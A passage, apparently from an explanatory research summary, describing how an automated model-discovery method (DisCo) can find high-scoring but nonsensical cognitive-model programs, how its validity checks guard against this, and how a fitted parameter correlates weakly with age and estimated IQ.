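A good score can even come from a program that makes little sense. In the best model found by starting from guessing, one line of code uses two numbers as the values of the second-stage states, and another uses the same two numbers as the values of the second-stage options. All five models from that starting point still beat the hybrid baseline. DisCo rejects some faulty programs, such as those that use a choice to predict itself. When Kwon and colleagues removed these checks and the step that deletes redundant parameters,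 the score in one search fell to an implausible 37.

They therefore also looked at whether the parameters were related to anything outside the task. In all five searches that started from the hybrid model with the checks in place, w was lower in older people (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in people with higher estimated IQs (0.12 to 0.19). These correlations are weak, and age accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in w. But they appeared in every search, so w may capture a real difference between people even if it adds little to predicting their choices.
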